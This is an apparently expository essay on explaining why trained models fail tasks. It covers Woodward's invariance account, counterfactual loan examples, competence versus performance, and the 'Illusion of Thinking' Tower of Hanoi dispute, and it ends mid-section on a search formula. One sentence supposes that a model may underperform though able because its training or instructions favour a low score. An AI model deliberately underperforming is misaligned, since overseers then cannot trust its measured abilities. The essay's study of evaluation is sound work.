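# Explaining why a learned system fails a task: counterfactuals, invariants and their limits

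## What a counterfactual explanation needs besides a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation accounts for an outcome by stating what would have had to be different for another outcome to occur. In machine learning, such explanations usually concern a single decision or error of a trained system. For example, a loan application was rejected but would have been approved if the applicant's income had been higher. The approach draws on the philosophy of science, where what makes a statement explanatory is an old question, and on more recent efforts to explain automated decisions to the people they affect.

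Some facial recognition systems recognised people with light skin well but people with darker skin far less accurately. This is a failure at the task of recognising anybody's face, where a failure is an output that falls short of what a stated task requires. The philosopher Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, phrases the request for an explanation as a contrast: why is the gap in accuracy so large, rather than much smaller? Philosophers call the alternative after "rather than" the foil. For a language model that gets a sum wrong, the foil may be the right answer: why 302 rather than 402? The diagnosis for facial recognition was that the training photographs showed mostly light-skinned faces, and more representative collections reduced the gap significantly.

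The counterfactual explanation is that the gap would have been smaller if the training data had contained more dark-skinned faces. This is useful but incomplete, because we still don't know how many more faces would have been needed, whether the number of people or the number of pictures matters, or whether the same remedy would work on another system.

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training works through example data and alters the weights step by step to reduce the model's error. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training that adapts a trained model to some purpose. Most current models are neural networks, which compute in stages called layers, each taking in the previous layer's output. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.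 Language models take in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, gives the example of "camembert", which might be split into "cam", "emb" and "ert".

Anyone who has a model's weights can answer any what-if question about its output by computing the output for the changed input, but only one question at a time. Millière and Buckner point out that a complete mathematical description of a language model, an enormous composite of operations across many layers, would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context. An explanation has to cover more than a single case while being simpler than the complete function.

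### Woodward's account

According to *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (Woodward and Hitchcock, 2003), the view that every successful explanation must appeal to laws dominated the second half of the twentieth century. In Carl Hempel's version, the best known, explaining an event means deriving it from laws of nature and a statement of the circumstances. Wesley Salmon's counterexample shows that such a derivation can fail to explain. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so Mr Jones does not get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are irrelevant because Jones would still not be pregnant if he had thrown them away.

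The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on a requirement that this derivation doesn't meet. According to *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000), an explanation has to show how the outcome would change if the factors behind it changed. If a sealed, rigid container of gas at 300 kelvin and 100 kilopascals is heated to 330 kelvin, the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, implies that the pressure rises to 110 kilopascals. The law also implies that the pressure would have been 120 kilopascals at 360 kelvin, and 55 at 330 kelvin in a container twice the size. Hempel's model requires only that the 110 follow from the premises. For Woodward, the other values matter just as much because they show what the pressure depends on.

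The meaning of "if the factors changed" depends on how they change. A barometer falls before a storm, so in one sense it is true that if the reading were falling, a storm would be coming. But tampering with the dial can't prevent a storm. Woodward imagines an experimenter who picks readings with a random number generator and fixes each one by driving a nail through the dial. The readings then stop correlating with storms, because both had depended on atmospheric pressure and the nailed reading no longer does. The relevant what-if questions are about changes of this kind, which Woodward calls interventions. His book *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets four conditions on an intervention *I* that changes a factor *X* to find out whether *X* affects an outcome *Y*. In a drug trial, *X* is taking the drug, *Y* is recovery, and *I* is the assignment of patients to groups.

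1. *I* causes *X*. The assignment really does settle who takes the drug.
2. *I* acts as a switch that disconnects *X* from its usual causes, so the patients' own preferences no longer play a part.
3. *I* affects *Y* only by way of *X*. A placebo effect violates this, since being in the treatment group then helps patients whatever the drug does.
4. *I* is statistically independent of causes of *Y* that work by some other route. A treatment group that was healthier to begin with would violate this one.

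A repair to a face recogniser could fail the last two requirements. Suppose a team adds photographs of darker-skinned people and moves to a larger network in the same release. If the gap then narrows, the cause may be the photographs, the network, or both.

The conditions use the word "cause", which looks circular, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* accepts that they cannot reduce causal claims to non-causal ones. Woodward replies that the circularity is not vicious. An experimenter testing whether the drug works has to know about how it was assigned and about other causes of recovery, but does not have to know beforehand whether it works.

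The rest of the definition is short. Let *Y* = *G*(*X*) be a proposed relation between a factor and an outcome. A testing intervention moves *X* from *x*₀ to *x*₁, where *G* gives different outcomes for the two values: *G*(*x*₀) = *y*₀, *G*(*x*₁) = *y*₁, and *y*₀ ≠ *y*₁. The relation is invariant if it holds under at least one testing intervention, that is, if *Y* really does go to *y*₁. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the form of a whole explanation:

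*X*₁ = *x*₁, …, *X*ₙ = *x*ₙ
*Y* = *g*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ)
therefore *Y* = *y*

The top line gives the actual values of the factors, the middle line the invariant relation, and the bottom line the outcome. Mr Jones's pills are not part of the explanation, because no change to them would affect the outcome.

### Narrow relations and deep ones

Woodward deliberately sets a low bar by requiring only one testing intervention. He takes an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, in which someone drives a car along a flat, dry road and records the top speed for each position of the gas pedal. The resulting curve may be very accurate, but it will fail on a hill, in a head wind, with a different fuel mixture, after a mechanic has cleaned the spark plugs, or if the driver presses the pedal hard enough to break it. Even so, Woodward holds that within those limits the pedal's position explains the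 car's speed, because pressing the pedal further would have made the car go faster and the curve gives the amount.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses Hooke's law for springs as another example of a relation that holds only within limits. A spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre pulls back with 10 newtons when stretched by 5 centimetres and with 20 when stretched by 10. If it is stretched far enough, it breaks and the formula no longer applies. The set of changes over which a relation holds is its range, and a relation with a small range is a narrow invariant. It need not be a law of nature, and it may have exceptions outside its range. This is useful for studying trained models, because a relation that holds for one model on one kind of input can still explain something within that range.

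Explanations above the threshold differ in depth, which for Hitchcock and Woodward depends mostly on the range of changes under which a relation holds. In their example, a plant's height *Y* depends on water *X*₁ and fertiliser *X*₂ by a simple sum, *Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*, where *U* stands for unknown sources of error. If *a*₁ is half a centimetre per litre, ten more litres over the season should add five centimetres. This relation explains something about the plant, but it fails if all ten litres are poured on the last day of the season. Replacing total water with the water received in each week gives a deeper explanation, because the new relation is less sensitive to how the water arrives. A theory of the plant's physiology should be deeper still.

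They list seven ways in which one relation can be more invariant than another. Some are unsurprising, such as greater accuracy over the same range, or a wider range that includes the old one. The way they regard as perhaps the most fundamental is to turn something the old relation treated as background into a variable in the new one. Galileo's law of free fall, *h* = 4.9*t*², gives 44 metres for a fall of three seconds, but on Mars the right answer is about 17. Newton's theory gives both figures because it includes the planet's mass and radius, which also explain why the constant in Galileo's law is 4.9.

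Another item on the list is that an explanatory relation has to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, not just at scattered points. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate this with a modified version of Galileo's law, whose extra terms vanish at a few chosen heights, so it gives the correct result there but fails everywhere in between. They compare it to a broken watch, which is exactly right twice a day, and do not consider it explanatory at all.

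They also distinguish range from scope, which is the number of different systems a generalisation covers. If one neural circuit occurs in snails and humans, and another occurs in a single species of snail, generalisations about the first have more scope. They may still survive exactly the same interventions as generalisations about the second, in which case, on this account, they explain no more deeply. Similarly, finding the same pattern in ten trained networks can help predict an eleventh, but it is no substitute for altering the inputs or weights of one network and seeing whether the pattern survives.

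### One refused loan

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, chiefly for the benefit of the person on the receiving end of a decision. In their definition, an explanation states that the system returned a score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that with other values for those variables, and everything else constant, it would have returned a different score *p*′. They wanted this to help people understand a decision and to show them what to change in order to get a better one. (Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so as to make a model fail, have much the same form.)

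The definition contains no *G*, and White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) object to this omission in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*. They use the term "counterfactual instance" for a single altered case in which the outcome would have been different. In their example, a bank's system declines a loan to Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns 32,000 dollars. The counterfactual instance is the same man with an income of 35,000 dollars, whose application succeeds.

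This leaves a lot undecided. Here are three invented rules that a bank's system might follow. Rule A requires an income of at least 35,000. Rule B is the same, except that an MBA counts as an extra 1,000 of income. Rule C requires income plus 500 for each year of age to total at least 57,500.

| Applicant | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000, aged 45, graduate (Mr Jones) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
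| 35,000, aged 45, graduate (the instance) | accept | accept | accept |
| 34,000, aged 45, MBA | refuse | accept | refuse |
| 32,000, aged 51, graduate | refuse | refuse | accept |

All three rules are consistent with everything Mr Jones has learned, but they differ on what he might do next and on what mattered in his case. Under rule C, two years of age were worth as much as 1,000 dollars, while under rules A and B his age had no effect. White and d'Avila Garcez give a version of the MBA case as an example of something the instance would not reveal. They also raise the possibility that Mr Jones's salary made no difference until it reached a threshold of exactly 35,000 dollars, though his score may instead have risen with every extra dollar. An instance that gives only the two verdicts cannot distinguish these possibilities. Nor can it reveal an interaction, where the effect of one feature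 depends on the value of another, as it would if an MBA counted only for applicants under 40.

The instance has a separate weakness as advice because it holds every other feature constant, when in practice other features may change too. If Mr Jones gets to 35,000 by changing jobs, and the bank also looks at how long an applicant has been with the same employer, then one action has changed two features and the instance no longer describes him. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues made this objection in general form and proposed using a causal model of the person's circumstances to search for the easiest set of actions. They acknowledge that such a model is rarely available. White and d'Avila Garcez leave this problem aside because they ask why the system gave the output it did, and changing one input while holding the others constant is the right experiment for that question.

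### A local equation

They propose that an explanation should include both counterfactual instances and the missing relation, an equation that is at least approximately true and supports those instances. The equation need only hold near the case in question, like the curve for the gas pedal.

White and d'Avila Garcez's own method, CLEAR, produces such equations. It makes many artificial variants of the case by replacing some of its features with random values, runs every variant through the model, and fits a regression equation to the results, weighting each variant differently. It also queries the model to look for actual counterfactual instances and adds them to the regression data. LIME, an older and better-known method, fits local equations in a similar way but does not produce counterfactual instances.

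CLEAR's worked example uses Adult, a standard data set in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A neural network gave one person a probability of 0.26. Changing that person's marital status to "married" and running the network again gave 0.57. CLEAR's equation had predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports the difference, 0.04, as the "fidelity error" along with the equation.

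The reported error is arguably the most valuable part of this, because it makes the explanation checkable. Anyone can pick another change, compute the equation's prediction, run the model and compare the two. How much an error of 0.04 matters depends on how close the scores are to the decision threshold. If scores of 0.5 and above count as a yes, then 0.57 and 0.61 lead to the same decision, but 0.48 and 0.52 do not. A small error at one point also doesn't show how far from the original case the equation stays accurate. Marital status is only one feature that could be changed, and the fit may be much worse for others.

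To be approximately true, the equation may need logistic functions, exponents and interaction terms, which most bank customers cannot use, though a data scientist can. White and d'Avila Garcez would show different people different amounts of the equation. A customer may want only the features that mattered most, while a specialist may want the whole equation, partly because an odd term can be a sign that the prediction is untrustworthy.

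### Is an instance on its own an explanation?

White and d'Avila Garcez claim in their title that counterfactual instances explain little. By Woodward's standard, "little" seems about right and "nothing" would be too strong. Woodward allows that a statement such as "the short circuit caused the fire" is explanatory without any derivation, since it answers a what-if question. A true counterfactual instance also answers one. The philosopher Sam Baron argued similarly in 2023 that counterfactual explanations can give causal understanding, within limits, because they pick out difference-makers, the factors that would have changed the output had they been different. White and d'Avila Garcez themselves grant that instances may be causal explanations, though "at best, shallow" ones.

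How much one difference-maker explains remains in dispute. Hitchcock and Woodward discuss a close parallel, David Lewis's theory that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. They object that each causal claim on that theory answers only whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, not how it would have varied had the cause been stronger or weaker. Similarly, the instance is a complete answer for Mr Jones if he only wants to know whether 35,000 would have been enough. It does not help him if he is wondering about 34,000, or help an engineer who wants to know which other applicants the system will turn down. As with the broken watch, an instance is a single correct point, and it does not guarantee that nearby points behave the same way.

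Buijsman applied the idea of depth to AI in a 2022 paper, which treats the explanation of an output as a generalisation about counterfactual cases. The explanation is better when the generalisation is more accurate, covers more, or uses more abstract variables. For example, a relation between refusals and debt-to-income ratio would be deeper than a list of the amounts at which particular applicants are refused. The complaint about instances then becomes one of degree, since a single instance has little depth and a local equation has more.

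More recently, Buijsman has questioned whether any of this is causal. A trained model, he argues, is a mathematical function that different computers can run, and its output depends on its input as the result of a calculation depends on the numbers that go in. White and d'Avila Garcez, by contrast, take the values of the features to cause the prediction. The experiments are the same on either view, and Buijsman finds that changes to a model can meet Woodward's four conditions with the word "cause" removed. Some conditions are very easy to meet. For instance, a new input can affect the output only through the function. The direction of explanation is harder to establish, because one can often calculate the nearest input that produces a desired output, so the dependence seems to run both ways. Buijsman's solution is that a program runs in a fixed order, with the training data before the trained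 model and the input before the output.

### Three things called "invariant"

The word "invariant" has other uses in machine learning, and two of them are easy to confuse with Woodward's.

In the first sense, a model is "invariant" to a change if its output stays the same when the change occurs. Insensitivity is a better name for this. A face recogniser should be insensitive to lighting, but a bank may not want its loan system to be insensitive to income between 32,000 and 34,999. Insensitivity is nearly the opposite of invariance in Woodward's sense, which requires a testing intervention to change the outcome. Like Mr Jones's pills, a factor to which the output is insensitive does not explain the output.

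The distinction has mattered in research on attention weights, the numbers in many neural networks that set how much each part of the input counts at a given stage. Researchers had been presenting large weights as explanations of the output. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) reviews experiments that tested this. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that they could sometimes scramble the weights at random without loss of performance, and Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith could in some cases set more than 90 per cent of them to zero. If the output stays the same under such changes, the particular weights do not explain it. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter then showed that some of the tasks were so easy that the networks did not need attention at all, so the result holds only for those networks on those tasks.

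The word can also refer to a constraint that every item in the training data satisfies. Suppose that all the past applicants in the bank's files were graduates. "Every applicant is a graduate" is then a regularity like one of Woodward's examples, that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. That regularity would have survived many changes elsewhere, such as a change in the barometric pressure in Paris. But it would have failed if someone had put a penny in the pocket, because the penny would not have become a dime. The bank's regularity would likewise fail if a non-graduate applied. Since the files include only graduates, they contain no evidence of what difference education makes, and training could not correct how the model treats non-graduates. The model will still return a decision for a non-graduate, but the only way to find out what that decision is will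 be to run the model.

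## How explaining a failure differs from explaining a behaviour

Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan to a non-graduate. The refusal is a behaviour, meaning something the system does on a given input, described without saying whether it is right. It is also a failure if the task is to predict who will repay and this applicant would have repaid, but it is a success if the task is to apply a written policy of lending only to graduates.

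Stating a failure therefore means saying what the system does, what the task requires, and where the two differ, whereas stating a behaviour means saying only the first. *BeyondBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in language models, gives an example from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, this takes at least 127 moves. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, produced a list of 63 moves that ended with a statement that all the disks were on the target peg. The first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3.

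*BeyondBench* classifies this as a failure of state management, meaning that the model lost track of where the disks were. That is plausible, but a bare list of moves would look the same if the model had tracked the disks correctly and then chosen a bad move. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same puzzle, gives the model the optimal strategy and asks it to write each move and the resulting arrangement of the disks. An illegal move after a correct arrangement is an error in choosing moves, while a wrong arrangement after a correct move is an error in tracking.

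### The foil that comes with the task

Someone who asks why a system behaved as it did has to specify the foil, which is the alternative they are contrasting the behaviour with. When they ask about a failure, the foil is already given, because the task defines what should have happened instead.

Suppose a language model gives 302 as the answer to 147 + 255. Column addition needs two carries here, one from the units to the tens and another from the tens to the hundreds. Making the first and dropping the second gives 302, so the missing carry into the hundreds explains why the answer is 302 rather than 402. One could also ask why the answer is 302 rather than 392, which is the result of not carrying at all. The explanation is then the carry into the tens, which the model did make. This second question is about the same output but not about the error.

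When a task has many acceptable outputs, the question "Why did it fail rather than succeed?" has several good answers, depending on which success the questioner has in mind. For example, many programs would meet a typical specification, and a faulty program may differ from one of them by a single line but need a complete rewrite to match another.

### Broken, or working as learned

The model could have dropped the carry for two different reasons. The first is that it learned to carry only from the units column. This rule correctly gives 382 for 147 + 235, where only the units need a carry, but it gives 317 for 162 + 255, where the right answer is 417. The same rule explains both the successes and the failures. The model applies this rule as it learned it, so nothing in the model is broken, but the rule doesn't fit the task.

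In the second case, the model has learned to carry correctly in every column, but a damaged copy of its weights sometimes loses a carry. The learned rule explains the model's successes, but its failures come from the damage. An undamaged copy of the weights would fix this model but not the first, which needs different training.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss a real failure that looks like a poor fit. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, early or smaller language models often answered "two", although the Ark in the Bible is Noah's. The models seem to have matched the question to a learned pattern that links a biblical figure, animals and an Ark to the answer "two". The same pattern gives the right answer when the question names Noah. People also make this mistake, which psychologists call the Moses illusion.

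The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that correct representation explains successful behaviour and incorrect representation explains unsuccessful behaviour. Yetman (2025) disagrees in *Representation in large language models*, using the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who lines up the map's compass rose opposite to a real compass will reliably get lost, even if the map is perfectly accurate. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will still serve a driver who stays on the highways. If Yetman is right, an inaccurate representation inside a model may have nothing to do with its failure, and an accurate one may be part of the cause, depending on how the rest of the model uses it.

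The philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay "Intentional Systems" (1971) describes three ways of predicting what a chess-playing computer will do. One can ask what the best move would be, assuming the machine is trying to win, consult the design of its program, or work from the physics of its parts. The third way would be far too laborious for predicting chess moves. Dennett thought that people turn to it mainly when something breaks down, for example when the computer doesn't respond because nobody has plugged it in.

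Some failures of language models do need a lower-level explanation in this way. Many models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", and asking what a good speller would say doesn't help explain the mistake. The explanation is in how the model receives text. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the word may arrive as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit of perception.

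But Dennett's account assumes that the system was following a design and then departed from it. Engineers choose a network's architecture, its training data and the error it should reduce, but training sets the weights, so no specification exists of what each weight ought to be. The adder that carries only from the units has therefore not departed from a design. Its rule explains 302 better than a list of its weights would, and we explain its correct answers at the same level. Similarly, when people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, as they often do, psychologists usually attribute the error to a rule of thumb that works in other circumstances, not to brain damage.

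### One repair or two

Failures can be easier to explain than successes. Suppose a system totals a photographed shopping receipt in three stages. Stage A reads the numbers, stage B picks out the ones that are prices of items, and stage C adds them up. The total is right only if all three stages work, so an explanation of a correct total has to cover all of them. An explanation of a wrong total may need to cover only one. If A misreads a price while B and C work, repairing A is enough to correct the total.

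The difficulty arises when two stages are broken. Suppose the items cost 4.50, 3.20 and 8.70, so the total should be 16.40. Stage A reads 3.20 as 8.20, and stage B counts the customer's 2.00 in change as an item.

| Repair | Total | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.40 | no |
| A only | 18.40 | no |
| B only | 21.40 | no |
| A and B | 16.40 | yes |

When stages A and B are both faulty, no single change restores success. An engineer who repairs A, sees another wrong total, undoes the repair and tries B will wrongly conclude that neither stage was at fault. The engineer can find out that A matters by repairing it when B is already working.

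How often this happens depends on how reliable the stages are. If each stage works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the system succeeds in 72.9 per cent of runs (0.9³). Exactly one stage is broken in 24.3 per cent of runs and two or more in 2.8 per cent, so about a tenth of the failures have no single repair. If each stage works only half the time, the system succeeds in 12.5 per cent of runs, and four out of seven failures have no single repair. Single-change explanations therefore work best when each stage is reliable. The stages may not be independent, however, since a blurred photograph could make both A and B fail.

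The choice of foil matters here too. Repairing stage A alone reduces the error from 7.00 to 2.00, but a pass-or-fail mark would not show this improvement because the total is still wrong. Stage A is a complete answer to why the total is so far out, rather than only slightly out. The answer to why the total was exactly 23.40, rather than any other wrong number, involves all three stages, including C, which correctly added up what it received. Explaining the exact output is explaining a behaviour, which takes as much work for a wrong total as for a right one.

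The asymmetry depends on how the parts are arranged. If the system had two readers and needed only one, a single working reader would be enough to explain a success, but a failure would require faults in both. Neural networks can contain such backups, which complicates experiments on their components. Long step-by-step tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi are more like the receipt system, because one illegal move invalidates the whole solution.

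### Checks before blaming the system

A student can pass a test by cheating, or fail it out of nerves despite knowing the subject. Since Noam Chomsky's 1965 work on grammar, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence, the knowledge underlying a capacity, from performance, the observed behaviour. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of humans and machines in 2020. To avoid presupposing that machines know anything, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

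They complain that researchers almost always apply the distinction to language models in one direction, suspecting memorised answers when a model scores well but rarely suspecting that something obstructed a real ability when it scores badly. They describe three possible obstacles.

A model can fail a task because of an auxiliary task demand, an extra requirement unrelated to the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. They asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. A model may favour grammatical sentences but lack the separate skill of judging sentences on request. Unequal test conditions can have a similar effect. In one experiment on subject-verb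 agreement in nested clauses, people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A system can also fail because it has too little computation. A language model that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount of work for each token, whereas one that writes out intermediate steps can use them in what follows. Reasoning models get extra training in writing such steps, and the same model can fail a problem with a small limit on "thinking" tokens and solve it with a larger one. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that gets extra computation without writing anything, by running its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. In one example, somebody putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars because something was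 "too big", and the model had to fill in what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

The third is interference from another process inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to lower its scores on new sums until a later phase of training removed the memorised answers. Before then, its outputs on new sums showed only failure, even though the network already contained a part that could do the task.

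A model may also underperform though able, because something in its training or instructions favours a low score.

One objection to this kind of explanation is that it can protect any claim of competence. Every task demands something besides the ability it is supposed to test, so a defender can always blame a failure on one of those other demands. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell whether that defence is right. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as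 a Python interpreter.

That reply can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, the models should do badly when they have to count without drawing any analogy, and they should recover on the shuffled puzzles when something else does the counting. An excuse that can't be tested in this way deserves little weight. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly require an excuse to explain the failure better than a missing ability would.

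Even when a model recovers with help, the help may have done part of the task. For Millière and Rathkopf, a demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability under test. It is debatable whether counting is independent in this sense, because finding the letter two places further on looks like a large part of solving the puzzle. They also propose a causal criterion, by which a failure is auxiliary if its cause lies in parts of the system that do not contribute to its successes. They consider looking inside the model the most direct way to find out, but researchers have mostly mapped circuits, the parts of a network said to carry out a task, on tasks that models do well.

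### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, started an argument in which almost all of these checks came up. The researchers tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of increasing size, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. Each model had 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight, which take 255. Near the size at which they failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most of their allowance remained unused. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

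Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, replied within days that the tests were at fault. The objection that held up concerns River Crossing. In this puzzle, actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), *N* pairs can cross in a boat for *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. With a boat for three, the limit is five pairs. The original experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs, which cannot be solved, and scored the models as failing them.

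The question of why a model failed to solve these instances rather than solving them has no answer, because no solution exists to serve as the foil. The revised version of the Apple paper drops them on the ground that needing a boat for four changes the structure of the puzzle, which understates the problem. It also points out that the models mostly collapsed much earlier, at three pairs and a boat for two. By the same formula, that instance is solvable, and it takes only 11 moves. The objection that some instances are unsolvable therefore accounts for the failures on those instances but not for the earlier collapse.

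Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, and the limit was 64,000. That would explain failures at thirteen disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those results. But most models collapsed before nine disks, where the full list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen concedes this in a revised version and argues instead that the models cut their answers short, quoting one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may well explain lists that break off, but it doesn't explain lists that contain illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around the 40th of 255.

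A system may fail because small errors add up. Lawsen gives the formula for this argument without endorsing it. If each token is right with probability *p* and mistakes cannot be corrected, all *T* tokens are right with probability *p*ᵀ. At 99.99 per cent accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer is entirely correct less than 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, this falls below 0.005 per cent.

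But a constant error rate doesn't fit the puzzle results. Something about the larger puzzles made each move more likely to go wrong. If attempts with eight disks go wrong at around move 40, the chance of an error is very roughly one in 40 per move. At that rate, fewer than half of the attempts with five disks would get through all 31 moves without an error (0.975³¹ ≈ 0.46), yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of them right. The same model made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, but got past move 100 with ten.

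Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether chance was responsible. Language models normally pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always took the most probable token. With random picking, it had succeeded in 18.2 per cent of attempts at that size. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

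The two sides' most striking experiments can be reconciled by dividing the task into three stages: finding a procedure, carrying it out move by move, and writing out the result. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. This suggests that the models had the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues put the procedure in the prompt and saw no improvement, as one would expect if the models' difficulty was not in finding it. Along with the early illegal moves, this points to a failure in carrying out the steps.

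By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, whether carrying out hundreds of steps is an auxiliary demand depends on which ability is being tested. Shojaee and colleagues set out to measure, among other things, how well models execute logical steps, which is also why they did not let the models use tools. Lawsen was concerned with whether a model understands the solution, which it shows by writing the program, and considered writing out the steps mere typing. Both could therefore be right. Much of the dispute was about what the task required, and the Apple paper was not always clear about this. Its prompt for Blocks World, another of the puzzles, specified the shortest solution, but its grading program accepted any valid one. A correct but roundabout answer would therefore fail the task in the prompt but be graded as a success.

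### How often is "fails"?

DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2 per cent of attempts. Whether that counts as failing depends on how often a model has to succeed, so a claim that a model fails needs to include a rate.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter even for very good models. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four closely related versions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across a family. All five scored 100 per cent when one success within a family was enough.

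The perfect score suggests that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently, though one success in several tries is weaker evidence when the answer is a small number a model could guess. The test also cannot show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong in four attempts. The scores are also changing, and Google's announcement of the test, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports significant progress by leading models over the preceding six months.

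Inconsistency across repeated runs of the same question is different from inconsistency across differently worded versions of it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) calls consistency across runs "sampling stability" and consistency across versions "perturbation stability". When the result changes but the wording doesn't, the difference comes from chance in the run. If the result changes reliably with the wording, something in the wording affects it, and one can look for that feature.

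An average score does not show whether a model fails occasionally on every question or consistently on a few. A score of 97 per cent could mean that every question goes wrong 3 per cent of the time, or that 3 per cent of the questions always go wrong. Requiring four correct answers in a row would reduce the score to 88.5 per cent in the first case and leave it at 97 in the second. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about land changes seen from satellites, ran each of 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 questions, wrong every time on 20, and mixed on the remaining 13. Its average was 89 per cent. If every question had had that chance of success, about 158 would have been right all three times and fewer than one would have been wrong all three times. Its failures are therefore mostly concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, had mixed results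 on 100 of the 226.

When a task allows partial credit, explaining a failure also requires choosing a pass mark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which scores models on programming tasks in unfamiliar code, reports 699 pairings of a model with a task, each run several times. Only 26 pairings earned full credit on every run, and 14 earned nothing on every run. For the other 659, whether the model failed the task depends on the pass mark.

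Rates also affect what counts as a successful repair. Suppose a model gets a question right one time in three. If someone rewords the question after a wrong answer and the next answer is right, that is only weak evidence that the rewording helped, because the old wording would also have produced a right answer one time in three. Five right answers out of five would be much better evidence, because the old wording would produce that result only once in 243 sets of five.

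## Finding a change to the input that turns failure into success

The most direct way to explain a failure is to edit the input until the system gets the task right, then look at what the edit changed. A person can do this by hand for a sum or a short question. But a photograph has many thousands of numbers, and an edit could change any combination of them, so researchers have a computer search for the smallest edit that works.

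### The search as a formula

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search as a minimisation with a condition attached:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′, where *y*′ ≠ *y*

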